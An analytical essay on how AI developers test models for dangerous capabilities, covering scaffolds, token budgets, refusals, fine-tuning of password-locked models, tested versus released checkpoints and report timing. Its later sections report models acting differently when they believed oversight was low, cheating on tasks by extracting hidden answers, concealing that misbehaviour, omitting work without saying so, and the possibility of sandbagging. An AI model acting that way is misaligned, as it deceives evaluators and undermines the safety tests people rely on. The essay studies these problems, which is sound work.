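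Testers sometimes withhold a tool on purpose. OpenAI's Deep Research, a 2025 system built to do research online, was tested without internet access so that it couldn't look up published solutions. It solved 70% of the professional challenges, but real attackers have internet access, so that figure probably understates what the system could do for them.

These are old models, but results on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a scaffold can hold back newer ones too. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model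 summarize old material, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

The difference was even larger for OpenAI's next model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got 62.7% from Astra with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning and summarized long histories. At Astra's "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The best run cost about $19,000 with the better scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

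ARC Prize used one minimal scaffold for every company's models so that the comparison would be fair. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a null result depends on finding the most that a model can do, and a minimal scaffold is poorly suited to that. Puzzle games that reward a good memory may exaggerate the effect, so the gap in hacking or biology could be smaller than 37 points.

OpenAI investigated because a low score on a public benchmark looked wrong to its staff. A developer may not search as hard for faults when its model scores low on a danger test, because that result is convenient.

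In a 2026 analysis of 18 models on a public leaderboard for AI agents, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, after accounting for cost and benchmark differences. Most scaffolds built for a particular task raised accuracy on it. But on one benchmark, the specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so a developer can't rely on one good scaffold for every later model. The leaderboard covers only a small sample of scaffolds, and some may work well only on their own benchmark.

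Other evidence suggests that scaffolds can make almost no difference. In February, METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the Opus 4.5 results, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of resamples of the GPT-5 results.

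METR also read the records of runs where the commercial products had done unexpectedly badly. In some, its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. A tester who looked only at the totals would have counted them as model failures.

The most likely reason METR's result differs from ARC Prize's is that the ARC scaffold had a defect, since it deprived the model of its memory. Fixing a defect can multiply a score, while improving a scaffold that already works may add little. Outsiders reading a system card therefore need to know whether the developer's scaffold had a defect.

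### One attempt or many

Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed only one attempt at such tasks in 2025, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten.

Success over several attempts is the fair measure if the user can tell which attempt worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Every model used the same scaffold and had ten runs at each task, and it could submit answers repeatedly within a run.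 In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, while in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

Resubmitting raised the average score on every benchmark, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Scores on it rose 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Even the 9-point gain reflects generous scoring, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

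So how many attempts a test should allow depends on the danger it measures. Hackers can easily tell whether an attack worked. AI researchers can run the code and compare the results, so 0.72 is the better estimate of how useful DeepMind's model was to them. People following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good, so a score based on the best of many answers would overstate how much the model helps them.

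### Computing time

Testers usually limit how many tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read and write) a model may use on a task. McFadyen and colleagues raised these limits well above the usual ones. The average gains were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
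| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are nearly as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because testers in that field already allow a lot of tokens. A developer that used a tighter limit would miss more of what its model can do. AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%.

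McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. If $y(B)$ is the success rate with a limit of $B$ tokens, their measure is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

which gives the rate of improvement in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million has a $g$ of about 10. The researchers treated anything below 1 as a sign that the curve had flattened. On AISI's collection of short hacking challenges, not one of the ten models they looked at had flattened by 50 million tokens. On the medical benchmark, every model had flattened within the usual limit.

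Tight token limits have hidden the most capability in tests of hacking. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is cheap for an attacker with one target, but the cost adds up for a tester who has to repeat dozens of tasks many times, which may be why low limits have lasted. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate exact success rates and could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

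By July, AISI could express the gap as a time horizon, this time defined by an 80% success rate. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one other recent model. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said the longest task in its collection was 12 hours long.

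AISI found that a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This is a serious problem for a finding that a model is not dangerous in cybersecurity, because OpenAI's High threshold depends partly on whether a model can carry out whole operations. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

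How hard a model reasons before it acts also affects its score. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's Astra announcement page. The page first gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, as 5.5%, then changed it to 11.5% a few hours later. OpenAI said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it might restore the lower figure. The lower figure is right for customers comparing products, but the higher one is more relevant to what the model could do in the hands of OpenAI's staff or someone who stole it.

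### Trained refusals

Refusals can lower a model's score even on harmless tasks. When OpenAI tested how well o1-preview could work on its own, the model often refused to rebuild OpenAI's programming interface and lost marks for it. Users can sometimes get around refusals. In a public contest to break o1's safeguards, about 5% to 6% of submitted attempts succeeded.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, measured models' chemistry knowledge separately from how often they complied with dangerous requests. They first asked chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough to avoid refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who used only the dangerous requests would have mistaken o1's more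 frequent refusals for much weaker knowledge of chemistry.

This is why developers make helpful-only versions, but they have not tested them consistently. Bowen and colleagues surveyed the published reports and found that OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without its safety training. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not clearly define the term. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safety measures in place, so the model could have scored low either because it was unable to do the tasks or because it refused to.

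Outsiders have since had better access in at least one case. Before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and what it called a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer of the usual restrictions.

### Further training

A tester may have to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts fail to reach. Removing the model's refusals doesn't bring out such an ability. Adler complained that developers mostly skip fine-tuning.

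To test how well a method draws out a model's hidden abilities, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

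On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model often performed well below the level it reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of whether Claude 3 could help with weapons and cyberattacks, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

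The team also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. This is a problem for testing dangerous abilities, because good examples are hardest to get when a model can do something that no available expert can.

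The results are encouraging about models from 2024, but they may overstate how well fine-tuning works. The models were small, and a simple password is probably easier to undo than whatever would hide an ability in practice. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects more generally that if a test model's secret is easy to extract, a method's success shows that the secret was poorly hidden, not that the method is strong. It also notes that password-locked models have proved easy to unlock.

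Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues set that possibility aside, but it matters for any model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are public or could be stolen. Even a thorough test of the original model would not cover what someone else later trained it to do.

### Models that recognize a test

The failures so far are accidents, and a tester can fix them with enough effort. A model that recognizes a test and changes its behavior in response is a harder problem, because more tokens or better tools may not help.

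OpenAI's system card for o1 describes early evidence from an Apollo Research test. In 37% of the test's scenarios, o1 pursued its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated and switched to its own when it believed it had little oversight. Apollo designed the scenarios to bring out this behavior, and the result concerns the model's goals, not whether it hid a skill.

Models differ in how aware they are of being tested. In METR's February comparison, GPT-5 often finished a fully automated test by offering the user more help, although there was no user. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, observed "substantial situational awareness" and found the model reasoning about the evaluation itself.

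If a model underperformed on purpose, the developer would see the same low scores as from a harmless model. In the earlier illustration, good tests caught 90% of dangerous models and left a 3% chance of danger after a null result. If a third of the dangerous models could hide their ability completely, the tests would catch only 60% of all dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a null result would rise to 10%. The real proportion that can hide their ability is unknown and could be close to zero today. It would presumably rise as models get better at telling tests from real use, which would make tests least reliable for the models where reliability matters most.

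GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehavior and would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because answering it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

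### Reasons the gap may be smaller

Some errors raise scores instead of lowering them. Leaked answers are one cause, and cheating is now a bigger one. In METR's June test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

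Like GPT-5.6 Sol, agents described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on other long tasks. Automatic grading can also be too lenient. OpenAI read every run in which o1-preview and related models had passed certain hard tasks, and found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is in one way stronger if it holds despite errors that inflate the model's score. But the usual correction for cheating can understate what the model can do. METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Breaking into the grading software also takes some hacking skill, which that score leaves out.

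Developers can also reply that real attackers may be worse than they are at getting a model to show what it can do. A developer has expert staff, as much computing power as it chooses to use, and helpful-only versions of the model, which rarely refuse requests, while a novice who wants to make a weapon has a public chatbot with its refusals in place. A careful test by the developer could well overstate the danger from such a novice.

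The reply is much weaker when the developer's test lacked something ordinary users get automatically. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex already use the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so a customer with no technical skill had a better set-up than the benchmark did. The reply also depends on attackers working alone and soon after the release. But good scaffolds spread, and only one of many users has to find a method that works.

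### How large the gap is now

The charge of weak elicitation was fair for 2024 and early 2025. The critics chose the cases above because they looked bad, so the cases don't show what was typical, but they include all three leading developers. Whether the charge is fair for the models of 2026 depends on the kind of danger.

In **cybersecurity**, the gap between measured and actual ability can be very large. The sevenfold difference in AISI's time horizons came from the token limit alone, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. For the strongest models, though, under-elicitation matters less than it did. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its short hacking tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens, so the tests had become too easy to measure them. OpenAI already treats Astra as Critical, its top level, so no hidden ability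 could raise that rating. The risk that tests miss a dangerous ability is now greater for models somewhat behind the leaders, if their developers test them with small budgets.

For **AI research**, the gap seems smaller but harder to measure. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed. Much longer runs may make more difference. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not on rebuilding existing software. Anthropic's experimental scaffold also more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance at speeding up code, so the gap may not have closed.

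OpenAI still relies on a null result for self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found that none reached High in self-improvement. METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the higher Critical level. But METR's own measurement had failed, so it based that judgment on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Those sources give reasonable evidence against a sudden leap, but weaker evidence about whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it.

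The evidence is thinnest for **biology**. None of the benchmarks in the token experiments tests the ability to make a weapon. The closest is probably the medical one, where extra tokens hardly helped. AISI also thinks that extra computing time does little when a model can't check its own work. This suggests a modest gap between measured and actual ability on written questions when the model doesn't refuse to answer. Refusals can decide the result, as they did in Astra's test of laboratory knowledge.

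Written questions only approximate what a person could achieve with a model's help over a long project. OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 system card that weeks or months of repeated use might have effects that its studies with human participants don't capture. The size of any such effects is unknown, so a developer that reports a null result in biology is assuming that they are too small to matter.

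## Was the released model the one tested, and was the report out in time?

Even a test that brings out everything a model can do applies only to the version tested. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, and some change it afterwards. Critics therefore complain that developers release a different version from the one they tested. They also complain that developers publish the evidence when the public already has the model.

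### The o1 dispute

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card that appeared to describe the model on sale. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced, on several of OpenAI's own tests. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, asked what OpenAI had done to make it worse.

Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon. Roon said OpenAI had run its preparedness (dangerous-capability) evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon wrote that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and was not sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

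Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon replied that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. The second reason seems to be an argument for testing the current version. Using a weaker checkpoint's scores in advertising would undersell OpenAI's product, but using them to certify the model as safe could put other people at risk.

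Mowshowitz had already drafted a review of the card when he learned this, and had to rewrite it. He objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially worse model under the name of the one it was selling, without noting in the card that the results were out of date. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a version that uses more computing time on each answer. He sent OpenAI a draft and his questions on the morning of 11 December and had no substantive reply by the afternoon of the 13th.

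Mowshowitz did not claim that o1 was dangerous. He would not have been surprised if it deserved a Medium rating in more areas than OpenAI had given it, but he would have been surprised if it deserved a High. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, so more Medium ratings would not have stopped the release. He worried that the same mistakes could later lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium and release it.

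According to the o1 card now on OpenAI's website, OpenAI tested refusals and resistance to jailbreaks on the release version, but the preparedness evaluations and the outside testing used a "near-final" checkpoint. So METR's result, which Mowshowitz found the most worrying in the card and assumed came from the final o1, came from an earlier version. Between the two versions, OpenAI improved how well the model followed formats and instructions. It called these changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and determined that the earlier results still applied. The card is still dated 5 December 2024, so a reader can't see when OpenAI added this information, though Mowshowitz's complaint suggests that it came after his review.

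This explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that o1 scored low on the collegiate hacking challenges largely because it was weaker at following instructions. If OpenAI then reduced that weakness before release, the published score is probably too low for the released model.

The rating was probably still right, since even o1-preview's better score was far below High. But OpenAI reports in the card only that it made a determination, and gives neither its reasoning nor any scores from the release version. It could have resolved most of the dispute with little effort by rerunning the automated hacking tests and publishing both sets of results. When OpenAI tested o3 four months later, it did finish with a round of automated tests on the launch versions.

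### What late training can change

Whether an earlier result still applies depends on why the model failed. If it failed because it didn't know enough virology, a few weeks of training in following instructions probably won't fix that. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. That is why it was relevant that o1's base model had stayed the same.

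Now suppose that the model knew enough but kept mistyping commands or forgetting what it had been told to do. Late training can fix that, and on long tasks the effect can be large. Take a hacking operation with 20 steps, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. If late training raises the figure for each step to 99%, its chance of finishing the whole operation goes from

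$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

The same training would add four points on a question with one step. So a change that looks incremental on a quiz could more than double a model's success at the long operations that OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover. The effect is smaller in real models because they can often correct their errors.

An unchanged base model is also less reassuring for reasoning models than for older ones, because OpenAI trains reasoning models after pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. OpenAI treats the largest of these runs as a source of danger. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that it had held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had made their training environment more secure. It restarted the largest on 28 August. "Post-training" can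 therefore mean anything from a formatting fix to a run that OpenAI won't start without extra security.

Late training can also lower a score by teaching the model to refuse, so a developer needs labeled results from both the final version and a helpful-only one.

OpenAI published paired results of this kind for three of its new tests of whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. OpenAI gives these scores in the Astra card:

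| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. On each test, the two versions' scores differed by at most a quarter of the distance from the better score to the threshold, so the choice of version probably didn't decide these results. But OpenAI doesn't explain how far apart in training the two versions were, and it calls its approach to the thresholds preliminary.

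### How recent cards identify the version

For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI was clear about which version it tested in self-improvement, the only area where it found the model below the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) bases that finding on "evaluations of final checkpoints". In the other two areas, OpenAI was already treating the model as High, so a stronger final version would have mattered only if it approached Critical.

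OpenAI was vaguer six months later in its capability assessment for Astra, where it generally attributes its own scores just to "Astra" or to a helpful-only model, without naming a checkpoint. It is more specific about outsiders' work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints. It took its scores on written virology questions from the ordinary version and some of its scores on longer tasks from the helpful-only one. Most readers would assume, as readers of the o1 card did, that OpenAI's own figures describe the released model. They may well do so, but the o1 card is a reason not to take that for granted.

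Anthropic gives more detail about which version it tested, but its statements conflict. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. At the start of the summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that it tested several snapshots. The final model tended to refuse in the expert exercises and in the automated tests about known biological weapons, so several of those scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. Only the automated tests about novel weapons used the final version throughout.

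For known weapons this makes little difference, because Anthropic already treats the model as over that threshold. But Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor sense of its own reliability and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. These closely match the complaints of participants in the expert exercises, who generally used the earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic acknowledges that such faults "may be more pronounced" in that version.

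So some of the evidence that the released model falls short comes from an earlier version that may be less capable. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final Mythos 5.1 and calls the earlier version representative. It holds its conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it gave the model the stricter biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. The finding may well be right, but someone who read only the summary would think that all the evidence came from the final model.

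Anthropic has a good general procedure. It tests several snapshots during training, then judges the release candidate on both its own results and the trend leading up to it. If scores hardly change over the last few snapshots, a developer can safely use an early result in place of a late one, but a steep rise would be a reason to test again. Testing several versions can also expose a bad test. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked out how many right answers one biology question had by using a label that testers had accidentally left in the software. OpenAI has since retired that test.

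Google's alert thresholds allow for a later version being somewhat stronger, but readers can't learn from them which version produced a given score. The version matters because Google has changed models without renaming them. For instance, it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 before putting it on general release.

### Updates after release

OpenAI also changes models after launch. It notes in the GPT-5.4 card that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. So OpenAI retests updated models on at least some measures, if only for comparison with new ones. But the new scores appear months later in another model's card, and readers can't easily tell whether a score changed because the model was updated or because the test was.

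OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. This sensibly avoids months of testing for every small fix, but someone has to run at least a few tests to find out whether a gain was unexpectedly large. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every update, and a developer could publish the results with each one.

A product can also change a lot while the model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots" to the Astra card. Dots are agents that run on Astra, work continuously, have their own computers and often hand parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI repeated many of its safety tests with the new software. For example, it checked whether malicious emails could hijack a dot and whether a dot would stop when someone withdrew its permission partway through a task.

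OpenAI did not publish new dangerous-capability results for dots. The appendix refers readers to Astra's ratings in biology and cybersecurity, and doesn't mention self-improvement, where Astra had a null result. Relying on Astra's rating is fine for cybersecurity, because Astra is already at the top level. But the lack of new results leaves a gap for self-improvement, since more time and a better scaffold can raise a model's score on long research tasks. OpenAI had already tested Astra with strong scaffolds, so a new test might not have changed the finding.

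Anthropic gave its updates to Fable and Mythos new version numbers (5.1 and 5.2) and published a system card for each, which makes them easier for outsiders to follow. But for models that don't advance the frontier, it may leave out the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

### The changing Astra figures

Scores that OpenAI published when it launched Astra changed twice by the next day, according to archived copies of the announcement page that Forlini compared. At 2:23 p.m. on 3 September 2026, the page listed a hallucination rate (how often a model makes up facts) of 4.2% for Astra. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

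Rivals' scores also changed. On a test of very hard mathematics, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Some changes went against OpenAI's interest. For example, Fable 5.1's score on medical questions rose from 56.6% to 58.1%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimate for the models customers could use. It didn't say what caused each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the checkpoint contributed. Some changes in rivals' scores may have had nothing to do with testing, because OpenAI usually takes those scores from published leaderboards.

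These were mostly marketing benchmarks, and they don't cast doubt on any particular danger rating. The one clear exception was the ExploitBench hacking score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity.

The episode still gives a rough idea of how precise any score is. If the threshold is 75%, a few points hardly matter to a null result when the model scored 40%, but they could overturn it when the model scored 73%. A few points also matter when what is measured is rare. Astra's hallucination rate fell by only 2.2 points, but that halved it. If a model completes a dangerous task 1% of the time in one run of a test and 3% in the next, the difference is only two points, but the model would be three times as useful to an attacker.

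Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the changes didn't surprise him, because the checkpoint, the settings and the scaffold are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch. If he is right, any danger test that takes weeks must start on a version that differs from the final one. Critics can reasonably demand that developers repeat the quick tests on the final model and say which of the slow ones they didn't repeat. Demanding that developers run every test on the final model would be reasonable only if they stopped changing it for several weeks before each release.

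Chen also wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a number. OpenAI does some of this in its cards, but not on its announcement page. The Astra card opens with a dated change log, including an entry for 22 September, when OpenAI corrected Astra's medical scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Two days after the date on its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that it had labeled "Mythos" but that showed results for Fable. Mistakes about which version was tested evidently happen even without a motive to mislead, and a change log at least lets readers find them.

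Developers can also overstate how well a released model performs. In 2025, the press accused Meta of advertising its Llama 4 model with results from an internal version that the public couldn't get. Meta denied it, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### When the reports came out

The complaint about late reports comes mainly from four releases in 2025. The table compares them with releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

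| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | No general release |
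| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | Two days at most |

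The release dates for the Claude models from June to September are inferred from the dates on their cards, because Anthropic says it publishes a card alongside each release. Anthropic announced the November models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz reviewed their card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The criticism was therefore fair in 2025 but is mostly out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their better record doesn't show that Google or xAI has improved, and those two companies account for half of the 2025 cases.

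### What a late report means

When a report is late, people outside the company see the evidence only after the release, when it is too late to object. The delay may also mean that the company released the model before it had finished testing, which would be worse because the company itself wouldn't have known what it was releasing.

OpenAI's delay in publishing the system card for deep research did real harm. Paying customers had been using the system for more than three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI could read the card, in which OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But OpenAI stated that it had finished its preparedness evaluations before the first customers got access. If so, only the report was late. The harm was also somewhat reduced because OpenAI at first offered the system only to subscribers on its most expensive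 plan, and published the card as it opened access to more people.

xAI's defense of **Grok 4** was similar but thinner. When critics accused the company of skipping dangerous-capability evaluations, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered publicly that this was false. The card came out six weeks after the release. "We tested it but haven't written it up" is a believable thing for a company in a hurry to say, and writing a long report does take time. It is less convincing as an excuse for publishing nothing, since a company that has decided a model is safe must already have some document or set of results on which it decided. A two-page summary would have been enough to show that the tests existed.

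Google argued that the first **Gemini 2.5 Pro** was an experimental release, meant to gather feedback, and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. It also said that it had already done its safety testing. By Google's standard the card was early, because the model became generally available only in June. That standard would suit a trial with a few hundred chosen testers, but not a model that Google offered to paying subscribers at once and to free users within days. Calling the model experimental doesn't change the answers it gives to someone looking for dangerous help.

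OpenAI had a better reason for not publishing a card for **GPT-4.1**, which was that it wasn't a frontier model. If a stronger model from the same company has already passed the danger tests, a weaker one will usually pass too. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it does less work for models weaker than its best. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one dangerous skill, so the argument needs support, such as a short note comparing the two models on a few relevant tests. Anthropic publishes full cards even for its weaker models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, for instance, covers a model that the company says doesn't advance its frontier.

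Publishing a report on release day shows that the tests in it were finished by then, but it doesn't give outsiders a chance to object before release. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It promised the details in the system card "at launch", and launched the model two days later. OpenAI's first warning, in August, had come unusually early, but nobody outside the company could examine the full case for the safeguards, or for the null result in self-improvement, until customers had the model.

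Anthropic came closer to giving advance notice with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it published a full card for the model but decided not to make the model generally available, and it planned to use the findings to inform later releases. Its first general release of a Mythos-class model came nine weeks later. The released model was different, so it still needed its own card, but critics had those nine weeks to examine and argue about Anthropic's methods.

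Losing the chance to object before release matters more when the developer can't take the model back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it if a reader finds a serious flaw in the report. Once a company has let people download the weights, an objection can only affect the next release.

### Less time to test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months for earlier ones. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that testing revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. A former OpenAI employee also told the newspaper that releasing a different model from the one tested was bad practice, the same complaint that had been made about o1.

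OpenAI answered that automation had sped up its evaluations and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It also said that the checkpoints it tested were essentially the same as the models it released.

The reply about automation is partly right. Computers can run thousands of test questions in parallel, and a score that took a week in 2023 may now take an hour. Other kinds of testing don't speed up as easily. Experts need time to learn how to get good work out of a new model, and laboratory studies are limited by how fast the lab work can be done. Some automated tests are slow too. Astra spent 29 hours on its first working browser attack and another 12 adapting it to the official version of the browser. A tester with three days could run several such attempts in parallel, but would have little time left to study the failures and try again.

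The most worrying detail in the Financial Times's account is that dangerous abilities were discovered in GPT-4 two months into testing, because it is direct evidence that a short test would have missed them. But this is one person's recollection about an old model, and the newspaper didn't report how dangerous the abilities were.

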